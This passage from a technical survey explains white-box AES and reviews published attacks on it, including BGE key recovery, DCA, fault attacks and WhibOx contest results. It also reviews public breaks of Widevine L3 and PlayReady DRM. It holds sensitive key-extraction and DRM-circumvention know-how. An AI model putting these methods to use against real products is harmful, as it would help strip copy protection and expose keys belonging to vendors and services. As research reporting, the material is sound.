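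Cryptographers have designed new ciphers for this purpose, including SPNbox and WEM. In a typical design, the vendor generates large tables from a short master key and ships only the tables. Rodrigues, Dahab and colleagues note in *A Minimal White-Box Dedicated Cipher Proposal Using Incompressible Lookup Tables* that such ciphers use more memory and run more slowly than standard ones. The size of the tables slows down copying, which helps most where the device has a slow connection or someone monitors its traffic. But an attacker who copies all the tables can decrypt whatever the original program could.

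### Turning AES into lookup tables

AES with a 128-bit key transforms a 16-byte block in ten rounds. Each round does four things:

- It combines the block with a round key derived from the main key, using XOR (written ⊕), which compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ.
- It replaces each byte according to a fixed public table called the S-box.
- It rearranges the bytes.
- It mixes them in groups of four by multiplying them by a public matrix. The last round omits this step.

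A lookup table lists the output for every possible input. One table for the whole cipher under a single key would be a perfect white-box program, because the attacker would see only inputs and outputs. But it would take up about 5.4 × 10^39 bytes, so Chow and colleagues approximated it with thousands of small tables.

The designers began by merging the key into the S-box. For each key byte k, the program stores a table T(x) = S(x ⊕ k), where S is the S-box. There are 160 such tables, one for each byte position in each round. The result of the next step, mixing, is the XOR of four parts that each depend on only one byte, so the designers could fold those parts into the same tables. Further small tables perform the XORs, four bits at a time.

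None of this hides the key yet. The S-box is public, so an attacker who reads T(0) can look up the input that produces it, which is k. The protection comes from random encodings applied to the tables.

### A toy table

Suppose a byte had only two bits and could take the values 0 to 3. Let the S-box map 0 to 1, 1 to 3, 2 to 0 and 3 to 2, and let the key be 2. The designer picks one random relabelling, f, for the table's inputs and another, g, for its outputs.

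| x | x ⊕ 2 | T(x) | Encoded input f(x) | Encoded output g(T(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The program contains only the last two columns. Sorted by input, they form the encoded table T′, which maps 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 0 and 3 to 3.

The next table has to undo g. Suppose the next step flips both bits and its output needs no encoding. The program then stores a table R′ that undoes g and flips the bits in a single lookup. It maps 0 to 2, 1 to 1, 2 to 0 and 3 to 3. To process x = 1, the program starts with the encoded input 0, which T′ maps to 1, and R′ then maps that 1 to 1. This is the correct result, since T(1) = 2 and flipping both bits of 2 gives 1, but the true intermediate value, 2, never appears in memory.

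In general, with ∘ meaning "applied after" and h as the output encoding of the second table, the encodings cancel like this:

R′ ∘ T′ = (h ∘ R ∘ g⁻¹) ∘ (g ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹) = h ∘ (R ∘ T) ∘ f⁻¹

An attacker who studies T′ alone learns nothing about the key. The true key is 2, but key 0 produces the same table if the input encoding maps 0 to 2, 1 to 1, 2 to 3 and 3 to 0. Changing the key only changes which input leads to which output, and a different input encoding can always undo that change. Each of the four possible keys fits the table in 24 ways, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one.

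The same holds at full size. Chow and colleagues compared an encoded table with a one-time pad, a cipher whose output fits every possible message equally well. Muir (2013) calculated in *A Tutorial on White-box AES* that a designer can build at least 2^354 different tables of the main type. The set of possible tables is the same for all 256 values of the key byte. This property is called local security, and it covers only one table at a time. Chow and colleagues recognised that an attacker would have to work on several tables together.

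### Mixing maps and external encodings

The real design encodes four bits at a time, because the XOR tables take two four-bit inputs. Such a small encoding relabels values but keeps the pattern of repeats. In the first row of the AES S-box, for example, four bytes begin with the hex digit 6 and four begin with 7. After relabelling, two other digits appear four times each. Patterns like this identify the row, and Chow and colleagues showed that an attacker could use them to recover the encodings.

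They therefore added mixing maps, random invertible linear maps that spread each bit across a byte or four bytes. The program applies them underneath the four-bit encodings. Undoing the four-byte maps requires extra tables, which roughly double the number of tables in each round.

The last layer, external encodings, makes the program take its input in one secret encoded form and return its output in another. Muir suggests that in a film service, the server can encode the encrypted film before sending it, and the viewer software can remove the final encoding during playback. An attacker who copies only the AES component then has a program that can't decrypt ordinary AES data, but one who copies the entire player also gets the code that removes the encoding.

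External encodings also protect the first and last rounds, where the cipher's input and output would otherwise be readable. According to Muir, an attacker can narrow the search for the key from 2^128 possibilities to 2^32 without them. Other researchers broke the white-box DES design soon after its publication by exploiting its weaker outer rounds.

The finished AES program consists almost entirely of tables:

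| Purpose | Tables | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Key, S-box and mixing step, and undoing the mixing maps | 288 | 294,912 |
| XORs within the rounds | 1,728 | 221,184 |
| External encodings, including the last round | 32 | 131,072 |
| XORs for the external encodings | 960 | 122,880 |
| Total | 3,008 | 770,048 |

A comparable unprotected AES program uses 4,352 bytes of tables and about 300 operations per block. The white-box version needs 3,104 lookups per block and about 177 times as much memory. Chow and colleagues considered this acceptable for decrypting other keys, which a player spends little time on, but too slow for many other uses. Hiding every weight of a neural network this way would take far more memory and computation.

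### How the 2004 attack combined the tables

The encodings between tables have to cancel, or the program would give wrong answers. So when an attacker runs several tables in sequence, the encodings between them drop out of the result.

In *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (2005), Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi used this to extract the whole key. They presented the attack in 2004, two years after the design appeared. They treated each round as four blocks, each mapping four encoded bytes to four encoded bytes. The encodings inside a block cancel, including the four-byte mixing maps, so the only encodings left are those on each input and output byte.

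One output byte y of a block has the form

y = Q(A(x₀) ⊕ B(x₁) ⊕ C(x₂) ⊕ D(x₃))

where Q is the unknown output encoding, and A, B, C and D are unknown functions that contain the key bytes. The attack proceeds in three stages.

1. **Remove most of the encoding.** The attacker fixes x₁, x₂ and x₃ and records y for all 256 values of x₀. They then change x₃ and record y again. Matching the two lists entry by entry eliminates A. It leaves a list of pairs of encoded values, and the true values in every pair differ by the same unknown amount. Other choices of x₃ give 255 such lists in all. The attacker calls one encoded value zero, picks eight independent lists to stand for the eight bits, and labels every other value by following the pairs. The labels equal the true values up to an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant.
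2. **Find the affine map.** The public mixing matrix multiplies the same input by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the output byte. Comparing output bytes therefore narrows down the map. To settle the rest, the attacker undoes the public S-box with each remaining candidate. Only the right one leaves an affine result.
3. **Read off the key.** Once the attacker knows the encodings on both sides of a round, the key bytes follow directly. The attacker does this for two neighbouring rounds, which shows the order of the bytes. The public rule that derives round keys from the main key then gives the AES key.

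Removing the encodings accounts for most of the attack's computation. Each encoding takes at most 2^24 steps to remove, each round has 16 encodings, and the attack covers three rounds. The total is 3 × 2^28, or about 800 million steps, which is why the literature reports 2^30. A PC from around 2012 could finish in a few minutes.

Chow and colleagues had estimated that the weakest type of table could be constructed in about 2^48 ways, which would take roughly three days to search at 1 GHz. They warned that such counts matter only if no efficient attack bypasses the search, and the 2004 attack did bypass it. They had no security proof, so they had also called for further analysis.

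Ludo Tolhuizen sped up the slowest stage of the BGE attack in 2012. De Mulder, Roelse and Preneel improved the other stages in *Revisiting the BGE Attack on a White-Box AES Implementation* (2013), bringing the total down to 2^22, or about four million steps. Much of the reduction came from a faster way to check whether a function is affine, which the attacker has to do repeatedly. The original attack computed all 256 of the function's values, but four are usually enough to rule out a wrong candidate.

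### Three repairs and how they failed

The 2004 attack prompted several new designs. In 2006 Bringer, Chabanne and Dottax added disturbances to the calculation to hide AES's algebraic structure. De Mulder, Wyseur and Preneel broke that design in 2010.

In 2009, Xiao and Lai proposed larger encodings, each covering at least two bytes, which they argued would defeat the 2004 attack. But every encoding was linear, and De Mulder, Roelse and Preneel exploited the linearity in *Cryptanalysis of the Xiao – Lai White-Box AES Implementation* (2013). A linear encoding always maps zero to zero, so the attacker can look for the one input that makes a table output zero. That input is an encoded form of two key bytes.

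To decode it, the attacker needs the table's input encoding. A general algorithm can find it by guessing how the encoding treats two 16-bit values, but this takes at least 2^44 steps per table. De Mulder and colleagues noticed that the attacker can learn from the next step of the program how the two bytes inside certain inputs relate to each other, and so has to guess only 8 bits for each value instead of 16. This reduces the work to about 2^29 steps per table, or 2^32 for the eight tables of the first round. They ran the main step 3,000 times with different random encodings. It succeeded every time and took about a minute on average, without optimisation. The full attack also recovers the external encodings.

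Karroumi's 2010 design failed for a different reason. It used dual ciphers, which are versions of AES rewritten in another mathematical notation. They give the same results as AES once the program translates their inputs and outputs. The design used a secret selection from the 61,200 possible translations, and Karroumi argued that this secrecy would raise the work needed for the 2004 attack from 2^30 to 2^93.

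De Mulder and colleagues showed in their paper on the 2004 attack that Karroumi's design is the same as the original. Every translation is a linear map on bytes, and the original design already hides its bytes behind random linear maps. Combining the two just gives another random linear map, so the translations add no protection. The 2004 attack works on Karroumi's design unchanged, and the improved version of the attack takes 2^22 steps.

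| Design | Published | Broken | Cost of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | 2002 | 2004 | 2^30, later 2^22 |
| Xiao and Lai | 2009 | 2012 | 2^32 |
| Karroumi | 2010 | 2013 | 2^22 |

Xiao and Lai's argument and Karroumi's figure of 2^93 addressed only the 2004 attack and did not show how well a design would resist a new one. As of January 2023, every published white-box version of a standard cipher had been broken. By then, attackers also had automated methods that require no knowledge of the design.

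### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Critics of DRM sometimes argue that this record was inevitable because mathematicians have proved obfuscation impossible. They are referring to a 2001 theorem by Barak and colleagues, from a year before the first white-box designs, which states that no obfuscator can give every program the virtual black-box property. An obfuscator here is a procedure that rewrites any program into one that does the same job. The rewritten program has the property if an attacker can efficiently learn nothing from its code that they couldn't also learn from the original's inputs and outputs alone.

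The proof uses specially written programs, each of which outputs a secret when its input is a program that behaves exactly as it does. Someone who has the code of such a program, however well obfuscated, can run it on itself and obtain the secret. Someone with only black-box access, who can submit inputs and read outputs, can't obtain the secret because they can't write a program that behaves the same way.

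AES is nothing like these programs. The theorem shows that some programs cannot be obfuscated, but it does not show that AES is one of them. Muir points out that people sometimes wrongly cite the theorem as proof that white-box ciphers can't work. He worked for Irdeto, which sells content protection, so he had an interest in the theorem not ruling them out. But Billet and colleagues reached the same conclusion right after breaking the leading design. They wrote that parts of their attack depended on features specific to AES, and that their practical evidence showed only that a strong white-box cipher is hard to build.

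The virtual black-box property is also stricter than a DRM vendor needs, because a program could leak some facts about its inner workings and still keep its key secret. Nobody has proved either that a white-box AES can resist key extraction or that it can't.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker standard that the theorem does not rule out. It requires only that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. Suppose some AES program of a given size hides its key. A vendor could take a plain AES program with the same key, pad it to that size and obfuscate it. The result would be indistinguishable from an obfuscated copy of the program that hides its key, so it would hide the key too. If no program of that size can hide the key, indistinguishability obfuscation does not guarantee any protection for it.

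In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to construct indistinguishability obfuscation from well-founded mathematical assumptions. Their result settled a major theoretical question, but the construction still requires far too much computation for any vendor to use it to protect a key.

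## Automated attacks on white-box ciphers and the public contests

Companies kept selling white-box ciphers after researchers broke the published AES and DES designs. Their strongest reply was that the academic attacks did not apply to their products. To use the 2004 attack, for instance, an attacker must know what kind of encodings the program uses and which tables perform each step of the cipher, and vendors disclosed neither. They also hid the tables in obfuscated code and changed the design once someone had broken it.

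Relying on a secret design goes against Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. But the vendors claimed only to delay attackers, and Bos and colleagues accept that finding the right tables in an obfuscated program takes a lot of time and expertise. This defence of secrecy fails only if an attack works without knowledge of the design. By 2016 researchers had published two such attacks, both adapted from attacks on smart cards.

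### Differential computation analysis

Attackers who measure a chip's power consumption compare many runs and look for statistical patterns. Differential computation analysis (DCA) applies the same statistics to a program's memory accesses, which a white-box attacker can record exactly. Bos and colleagues introduced it in 2016 and explained in 2019 why it works. Against AES, the steps are as follows:

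1. The attacker runs the program many times on different inputs and records what it reads from or writes to memory. Each record, called a trace, is a long row of zeros and ones.
2. The attacker guesses one byte of the key. For each input, they calculate one bit of the value that the first S-box lookup would produce if the guess were right.
3. They sort the traces into two groups, according to whether that bit is 0 or 1.
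4. They average each group position by position and subtract one average from the other.
5. They repeat this for all 256 guesses and each of the eight bits. The guess with the largest difference at any position is probably correct.

If the guess is right, the program handles the predicted value at some point in every run, and the averages of the two groups differ at that point. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is close to random and the averages are nearly equal. In one test on a program without internal encodings, the correct guess gave the maximum difference of 1, while a wrong guess stayed below 0.3. The attacker tests each of the 16 key bytes separately, so there are only 4,096 guesses in total.

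The attacker needs to run the program repeatedly and know either its real inputs or its real outputs, but doesn't need to understand the tables or remove the obfuscation.

In 2007, the researcher Brecht Wyseur posted a white-box DES program as a public challenge. Two people solved it independently in 2012, and one of them published a detailed account of his analysis. By contrast, DCA recovered the key from 65 traces, and the whole attack took less than an hour, including the download. Once the steps were automated, attacking another program of the same design took seconds.

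### Why the encodings leave a correlation

White-box AES hides its intermediate values behind secret encodings. *On the Ineffectiveness of Internal Encodings* (Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and colleagues, 2018) proved that the encodings from the 2002 design, which relabel four bits at a time, are therefore too weak to stop an attacker from making use of predictions of the unencoded values.

A table might take one byte and return one byte, with each four-bit half of the output encoded separately. An attacker with the correct key guess computes one bit of the unencoded output for all 256 inputs and sorts the inputs into two groups by that bit. The half that contains the bit has 16 possible values, each of which occurs 16 times. Eight of them occur only in the first group and the other eight only in the second. The encoding relabels the values but doesn't change which group each one is in.

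Now take any single bit of the new labels. It equals 1 in exactly eight of the 16 labels. If a of those eight fall in the first group, then 8 − a fall in the second, and the difference between the group averages is

|a/8 − (8 − a)/8| = |a − 4|/4

With the correct key guess, the difference can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and it is 0 only when the ones split evenly between the two groups. With a wrong guess, the same value can land in both groups, so the difference tends to be small. Bos and colleagues built 10,000 such tables with random keys and encodings, and DCA identified the key in all but three. The largest difference was 0.5 or more in 9,966 of them.

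The mixing maps of the 2002 design, which combine bits before the relabelling, do not reliably prevent this. A mixing map used alone defeats the basic attack if it combines every output bit with at least one other. But the attacker can then predict every combination of the eight bits instead of single bits, which multiplies the work by a modest factor. With 2,000 traces, the researchers also recovered a key byte from a public program that used both layers.

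Encoding whole bytes would close this leak in a single table, as the local security property implies. But a table that combines two encoded bytes has 65,536 entries, compared with 256 for one that combines two four-bit values. In the 2002 design, the tables that perform XORs within the rounds would grow from about 0.2 to 57 megabytes. The designers saved this memory by using four-bit encodings, which left the leak that DCA later used to find the key.

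### Differential fault analysis

In differential fault analysis (DFA), the attacker runs the program normally, then runs it again on the same input and changes a value in memory shortly before the end. How the output changes depends on the key. Researchers used faults against white-box DES as early as 2002. In *Unboxing the White-Box* (2015), Sanfelix, Mune and de Haas developed this into a general method for attacking white-box programs, and an attacker later used it on the software-only version of Widevine.

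Against AES, the attacker changes one byte just before the mixing step of the ninth round, the last round with such a step. Mixing spreads the error to all four bytes in that byte's group. If the first byte of the group changes by δ, the four results change by 2δ, δ, δ and 3δ, because the public matrix multiplies that byte by 2, 1, 1 and 3. The final round passes each byte through the S-box and combines it with a byte of the last round key.

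The attacker guesses those four key bytes, works backwards from the correct and the faulty output, and checks whether the differences fit the pattern. Of the 2^32 guesses, about a thousand pass if the attacker doesn't know which of the four bytes changed. A second well-placed fault usually leaves only the correct guess. Repeating this for the other three groups gives the whole last round key, from which the attacker can calculate the AES key.

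A fault in the right place changes exactly four bytes of the output, in known positions, so an attacker can inject faults at random until that pattern appears.

Both teams tested the same five public programs:

| Program | Cipher | Traces for DCA | Faults for DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyseur challenge, 2007 | DES | 60–65 | 40 |
| Hack.lu challenge, 2009 | AES | 16 | 90 |
| SSTIC challenge, 2012 | DES | 16 | 60 |
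| Karroumi's design, as programmed by Klinec | AES | 500–2,000 | 80 |
| NoSuchCon challenge, 2013 | AES with external encodings | Failed | Failed |

Attacks on the Hack.lu and SSTIC programs needed few traces because the programs had no internal encodings. The number of traces hardly matters, since each one takes a single run and most of these programs finish in under a second. Collecting 500 traces from Klinec's program took about 200 seconds on a laptop, and analyzing them took less than 30.

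### Defences that still worked

The NoSuchCon program resisted the automated attack because its designer had put secret external encodings on both the input and the output, so the attacker had no real AES input to base predictions on and no real output to compare. Bos and colleagues recovered its key with an algebraic attack, but only after laboriously removing the obfuscation, which is the work vendors rely on to protect the key.

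Few products can use this defence, because everything that exchanges data with the program has to know the encodings. Sanfelix and colleagues point out that a licence server and a player often come from different suppliers, and that card payment standards require unencoded output.

Other countermeasures come from smart cards and lose much of their strength in a white-box setting. A chip can detect faults by running a calculation twice and comparing the results, but a white-box attacker can copy the faulty result to both sides of the comparison. Chips also use masking, which splits each sensitive value into random parts so that no single part reveals it. A white-box attacker can switch off the source of random numbers, so designers have to derive the randomness from the program's input.

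Masking forces the attacker to combine several positions in each trace, and the computation required rises steeply with the number of positions. For one masking scheme, called SEL, Charlès and Udovenko reduced the time needed to break it from exponential to polynomial in the journal TCHES (2024).

Researchers have also continued to study fault attacks on ordinary ciphers. *MIFA* (2026) uses an optimisation technique to improve these attacks and examines two ciphers, one of which is DEFAULT, designed in 2021 specifically to resist DFA.

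These two attacks weaken the vendors' reply but don't refute it. Secret tables alone no longer stop an attacker who can run the program and see its real input or output, but obfuscation and anti-tampering code can still make the program hard to run under observation. Sanfelix and colleagues, who tested products for the security firm Riscure, also found several commercial white-box programs vulnerable. They didn't name the programs or say how many others had resisted, so their report shows that secrecy failed for some vendors but not how often.

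### The WhibOx contests

The WhibOx contests come closest to a controlled test of the secrecy argument. The organizers say they run them because some companies rely on home-made designs and on keeping their techniques secret. Since 2017, there have been four contests, held alongside CHES, an academic conference on cryptographic hardware. Designers submit a C program with a hidden key and don't have to explain how it works. Anyone may download the program and try to extract the key.

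| Year | Algorithm | Programs | Result | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | Attackers broke all during the contest | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | Attackers broke 24 during the contest and 3 afterwards | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | Attackers broke all during the contest | Less than 2 days |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | Attackers broke all during the contest | Almost 5 days |

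In the 2017 contest, only 13 of the 94 programs went unbroken for a day or more. Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg submitted the winning program. The other entrants included researchers from Philips, according to WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017).

The total of 94 overstates how complete the defeat was. Treff retested the entries in *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* (2019) and found that 14 were ordinary AES programs with no protection and 19 came from a single participant. DCA broke 50 entries, including all of these. DFA broke 14 more, half with a script and half by hand. DCA broke another five after Treff removed dummy code and similar obstacles.

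But of the 13 programs that had lasted at least a day, his methods broke only one. The original attackers had needed other techniques or more reverse engineering for the rest. This is the best evidence in the vendors' favour, because it suggests that a good secret design can still force an attacker to work by hand. It also means we can infer little about a competent commercial product from the worst entries.

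Biryukov and Udovenko won again in 2019. Three programs were unbroken when the contest closed, but that alone is weak evidence of their strength. Designers could submit until 1 August and attackers had to stop on 21 August, so a program submitted on the last day had to resist attack for only 20 days. The results slides of WhibOx (2019) show many entries arriving just before the deadline. The later breaks, 51 days after publication, are a better measure.

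In 2021, the organisers switched to ECDSA, a widely used digital signature method. DRM clients need signatures as well as decryption, for example to prove their identity to a licence server. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) reports that no entry survived more than two days. The winning designers and the team that broke the most entries, 92 of the 97, were among the paper's authors.

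Bauer, Drexler and colleagues (2022), in *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures*, found such programs especially susceptible to fault attacks. The algebra of the signature shows why. To sign a message with hash h, the program chooses a one-time secret k, calculates a public value r from it, and outputs r together with

s = (h + r·d)/k

where d is the private key and all arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. The 2021 rules required deterministic signatures, so signing the same message twice uses the same k. If the attacker disturbs the calculation of r in the second run, they get a second pair, r′ and s′, that satisfies the same equation. Two equations with two unknowns give the key:

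d = h(s′ − s)/(s·r′ − s′·r)

A single fault in the right place is enough, whereas AES needs several.

The 2024 contest again targeted ECDSA, but the rules now also allowed non-deterministic signatures. According to WhibOx (2024), a team from the security company IDEMIA submitted the best program, and a team from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) came second. Attackers earned the score of the most valuable program they broke. Each of these two teams has an attack score equal to the score of the other's best program, which indicates that each broke that program. The BSI team broke 46 of the 47 programs.

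Programs in the ECDSA contests also varied widely in quality. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, found that some contained the private key in plain text, while others ran inside an encrypted virtual machine.

### How contest conditions differ from commercial ones

Several contest rules favoured attackers. Attackers received source code, which could be obfuscated, whereas a commercial attacker usually starts from a compiled program. CryptoExperts' *The WhibOx Competition Returns* (2018) confirms that attackers in the AES contests also knew the input and output had no external encodings. Designers could not bind the program to one device, make it check with a server before decrypting, or send out an update.

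The rules also limited source code to 50 megabytes, the finished program to 20 megabytes and the average run to one second. These limits probably restricted designers little. The 2002 AES design needed less than one megabyte of tables, and a film player that took a second to decrypt 16 bytes would be useless. The rules therefore allowed many contest programs to be far larger and slower than a product could be.

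The rewards favoured designers. In 2021 and 2024 the prizes totalled $2,000, shared among the top three designers and the top three attackers. A pirate group has more to gain than that from breaking a commercial player. The 2024 scoreboard lists only eight attackers, so a program may have survived for days because few skilled people were working on it. Companies also had little reason to submit their best designs, since the contest made every program public.

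These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their size. Sanfelix and colleagues give the only estimate of what the missing layers add. In their experience, full protection against reverse engineering lengthens an attack by two to four weeks, but they published no data to support this. If the estimate is roughly right, a strong commercial program would resist attack for weeks or a few months, the same order of magnitude as the best contest entries.

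Vendors can work with a period of that length. According to Treff, the industry considers a version "secure" if it is not broken within a set number of days, and a new version is due before then. The new version needs a different design, because if only the keys and random tables change, an automated attack on the old version can be repeated in seconds or minutes.

Bos and colleagues add that frequent updates make sense only for data that soon loses its value, such as a live football match. Model weights keep their value for longer, and an attacker who has the encrypted weights and an old version of the program can keep working on that version until the weights lose their value.

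## Software-only streaming protection: Widevine L3 and PlayReady on Windows

Widevine L3 and the Windows version of PlayReady are commercial products of a kind the WhibOx contests could not test. Both decrypt films on the ordinary processor and rely on obfuscated code to hide their keys. Researchers have publicly broken both since 2019, either by attacking the cipher or by bypassing it.

### The three Widevine levels

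Widevine gives each device a security level that depends on where decryption takes place. Neodyme's *Diving into the depths of Widevine L3*, an analysis by a security firm, describes the levels as follows:

| Level | Where the keys are | Where the decrypted film is |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Protected hardware | Protected hardware |
| L2 | Protected hardware | Ordinary processor |
| L3 | Ordinary processor | Ordinary processor |

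Android does not offer L2, so a phone has either L1 or L3. Patat and colleagues explain that a phone uses L3 if it has no trusted execution environment, or if Widevine has locked it after tampering. Chrome and Firefox use L3 too, according to Threatpost's *Researchers Compromise Netflix Content in Widevine DRM Hack*.

Google requires much less of L3 devices than of L1 devices. Android Police's *Google's Widevine L3 DRM* (2019) reports that an L1 manufacturer must install the secure components in the factory or deliver them through an approved secure channel. An L3 device needs little more than "appropriate measures" to protect keys and content and a locked bootloader, which stops it from starting an unapproved operating system.

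In practice those measures are obfuscation and white-box cryptography. An Android phone stores its keybox in encrypted form, and obfuscated functions decrypt it when they need the root key. Desktop browsers have no keybox. Their Widevine module contains a white-box version of an RSA private key, which serves the same purpose as a phone's device certificate key.

A break on one platform therefore does not necessarily work on another. But all L3 versions receive the same content keys for a given film, so Patat and colleagues conclude that Widevine is only as secure as its weakest L3 version.

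### Two attacks on the cipher in Chrome

On 2 January 2019 the security researcher David Buchanan announced on Twitter that he had broken L3 after "a few evenings of work". He attacked L3 in Chrome on Linux using publicly available tools and differential fault analysis, which recovers a key by comparing a cipher's correct and faulty outputs. The key he recovered let him decrypt video with an ordinary media program.

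Buchanan published no code, and his tweets remain almost the only evidence for the attack. His claim became more credible later that year, when Fidus Information Security used a variant of his method to download an unprotected file of *Stranger Things* from Netflix. Fidus also withheld its code, so neither break gave ordinary users a way to copy films.

By late October 2020, Tomer Hadad had released a Chrome extension for Windows that contained a Widevine RSA key pair. He said he had extracted the private key by applying "some mathematical tricks" to the white-box algorithm of Arxan, a software protection vendor. This was a class break because users of the extension did not have to extract anything themselves.

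The sources disagree about how Buchanan's and Hadad's attacks relate. Neodyme says Hadad attacked an updated version that used RSA instead of AES. Patat and colleagues say only that Hadad, unlike Buchanan, identified the root key in Chrome as an RSA key. The two men worked on different operating systems and may have attacked different parts of the module.

Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2020) that it was updating Widevine's software DRM with the latest advances in code protection. In November it sent GitHub a takedown notice against copies of the extension. Kühn (2020), in *A Modest Proposal In The New Age of DMCA Takedown Aggression*, criticised Google for using copyright law against a free software project. Hadad wrote in a notice, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Widevine L3 Decryptor*, that the tool stopped working on 31 May 2021. If that date is right, the published key remained useful for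 about seven months.

### Finding the keybox in a phone's memory

Patat and colleagues recovered a root key without attacking a cipher. They began with the L1 program from other phones, which runs inside protected hardware. Its developers had not obfuscated it and had left in debugging messages that named its functions. The researchers used it to work out Widevine's protocol and the layout of the keybox, which always ends with a fixed four-letter marker and a checksum.

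They then studied L3 on the Nexus 5, the 2013 phone from their streaming tests. Its obfuscated functions are hard to read, but the functions that call them are not obfuscated, so the researchers could watch those calls to tell when the phone was using the keybox. The obfuscated code loaded the keybox into memory, used it, and released the memory without erasing it. Only one block of released memory had the size and marker of a keybox, and its checksum was correct.

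The attack required administrator access to the phone and exploited a programming mistake, which was that the code did not erase the memory first. Erasing it would have made the attack harder, but the code would still have had to load the keybox for each use. The researchers chose this attack because it did not depend on one particular kind of obfuscation.

To avoid needing administrator access to a phone, Neodyme's analyst ran the Android library in an emulator, a program that imitates another machine's processor and operating system. Getting the library to run took most of the project's time, partly because it rejected its stored keybox until the emulator supplied the matching serial number. Once it ran, he confirmed that the keybox could be found in memory.

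He also broke the cipher that encrypts the keybox in storage. The code was obfuscated, but a plot of its memory accesses clearly showed the repeating rounds of AES. He recovered the first parts of the key by disturbing fewer than ten runs. The program's tables matched a common fast implementation of AES, in which the tables are public and only the round keys are secret. This suggests that the key's secrecy depended mostly on the obfuscated code around the cipher.

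The library dated from 20 April 2018, about seven years before the 2025 talk on this research at hack.lu, a security conference. Because the library also predated Buchanan's announcement, the result does not show whether Google's later changes worked, but it is relevant to phones that still run software of that age.

### Reusing a licence and copying the output

A streaming licence should be valid for only one request and then expire. Widevine ties each licence to its request with a nonce, a random number meant to be used once. The device puts a nonce in its request, and the server returns it with the content keys. The device rejects the licence if the nonce does not match a recent request.

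Software on an ordinary PC gets random numbers and the time from an environment the attacker controls. An attacker who can make a nonce repeat can replay an old licence as the response to a new request, and one who can falsify the clock can keep using a licence after it should have expired.

*Narrowbeer* (Roudot and Sabt, 2025) reports flaws of this kind in Widevine's desktop software. The replay attack let a subscriber create licences that never expired and that people without a subscription could use. Roudot and Sabt tested it on real streaming services by repeatedly replaying the same licence on different desktop machines. The attacker does not need the content key, because the genuine Widevine module does the decryption.

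Researchers had studied the protocol less than the keys. As recently as 2024, *Formal Security Analysis of Widevine through the W3C EME Standard* (Delaune, Lallemand and colleagues) pointed out that the standard browser interface for DRM lacked a formal security analysis.

In *Defective by Design*, Roudot and Sabt (2026) captured the decrypted film itself. Widevine has to pass its output to the browser, and they found this step unprotected on both Linux and Windows. Audio leaves Widevine decrypted but still compressed, as does video in one common configuration, so an attacker can save both without losing quality. In other configurations, Widevine also decompresses the video and the attacker has to compress it again, but they found the loss of quality negligible.

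### Content keys from PlayReady on Windows

On Windows, PlayReady runs inside the Protected Media Path, a set of components meant to keep films and keys away from other programs. Microsoft protects this code with Warbird, which encrypts and obfuscates programs. Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP security research* (2024) found that Warbird had encrypted about 80% of the main code section in the PlayReady library it examined.

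The lab found two ways to get content keys out of the protected process. One relied on a short period during which Windows holds the content key in masked form. The mask is a fixed 128-bit value, m, combined with the key k by XOR. Anyone who knows m can remove it in one step:

(k ⊕ m) ⊕ m = k

The lab found only two masks across all the Windows versions it tested from 2022 onwards, one for Windows 10 and one for Windows 11. An attacker who learned a mask could use it on every PC with the same version of Windows.

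The other attack targeted PlayReady's white-box cryptography. The lab reconstructed the content key from the data structures that were supposed to hide it. Gowdiak (2024), in *Microsoft PlayReady white-box cryptography weakness*, considered this the more serious flaw because the structures have to stay in memory for as long as the film plays, whereas the first attack depends on a brief moment. He expected that fixing the flaw might require a complete redesign.

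The lab also extracted the private keys that identify a Windows PC to licence servers. With those keys, an attacker can request licences and decrypt content keys outside the protected process. The lab later used such an identity to restore its access to Canal+ after Microsoft revoked the set-top box certificate.

None of this required an exploit to gain higher privileges on the PC. The lab thought Microsoft might cite this as a reason not to treat the findings as a bug, since operating systems normally trust the PC's owner.

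The lab says it is a one-person operation and that it used only the shipped programs and public information. It spent nearly nine months on the research, after six months of work on PlayReady in 2022. The white-box attack, the identity keys and the proofs took about another month.

The lab checked its claims against licences from Canal+ Online, Netflix, HBO Max, Amazon Prime Video and Sky Showtime. Each licence has a signature made with a second key, which is encrypted together with the content key. The lab extracted that second key, recalculated the signature, and got the same value as in the licence. This is strong evidence that the content keys were real too, although the lab ran the check itself. None of the services clearly confirmed or denied that the keys were real. Amazon referred the findings to Microsoft and said it had seen no evidence of misuse against Prime Video.

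The attacks still worked in November 2024. Microsoft had asked for technical details in April, but the lab withheld them until 18 November because it wanted a commercial agreement. This delay probably made a fix harder. In October 2025 the lab found the same mask on a Windows 10 PC with the final regular update, but it did not report repeating the full attack then.

### Cipher, memory and protocol

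The attacks had different targets and gave attackers different things:

| Attack | Target | What it yielded | Reported access or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, 2019 | Cipher | AES key in Chrome | A few evenings |
| Hadad, 2020 | Cipher | RSA private key in Chrome | Effort not reported |
| Patat and colleagues, 2022 | Memory | Root key of a phone | Administrator access |
| Neodyme | Cipher | Key protecting the stored keybox | Emulator and a library from 2018 |
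| Security Explorations, 2024: mask | Memory | Content keys | Nearly nine months |
| Security Explorations, 2024: white-box data | Cipher | Content keys | Part of one further month |
| Roudot and Sabt, 2025 | Protocol | Reusable licences | Control of the module's surroundings |
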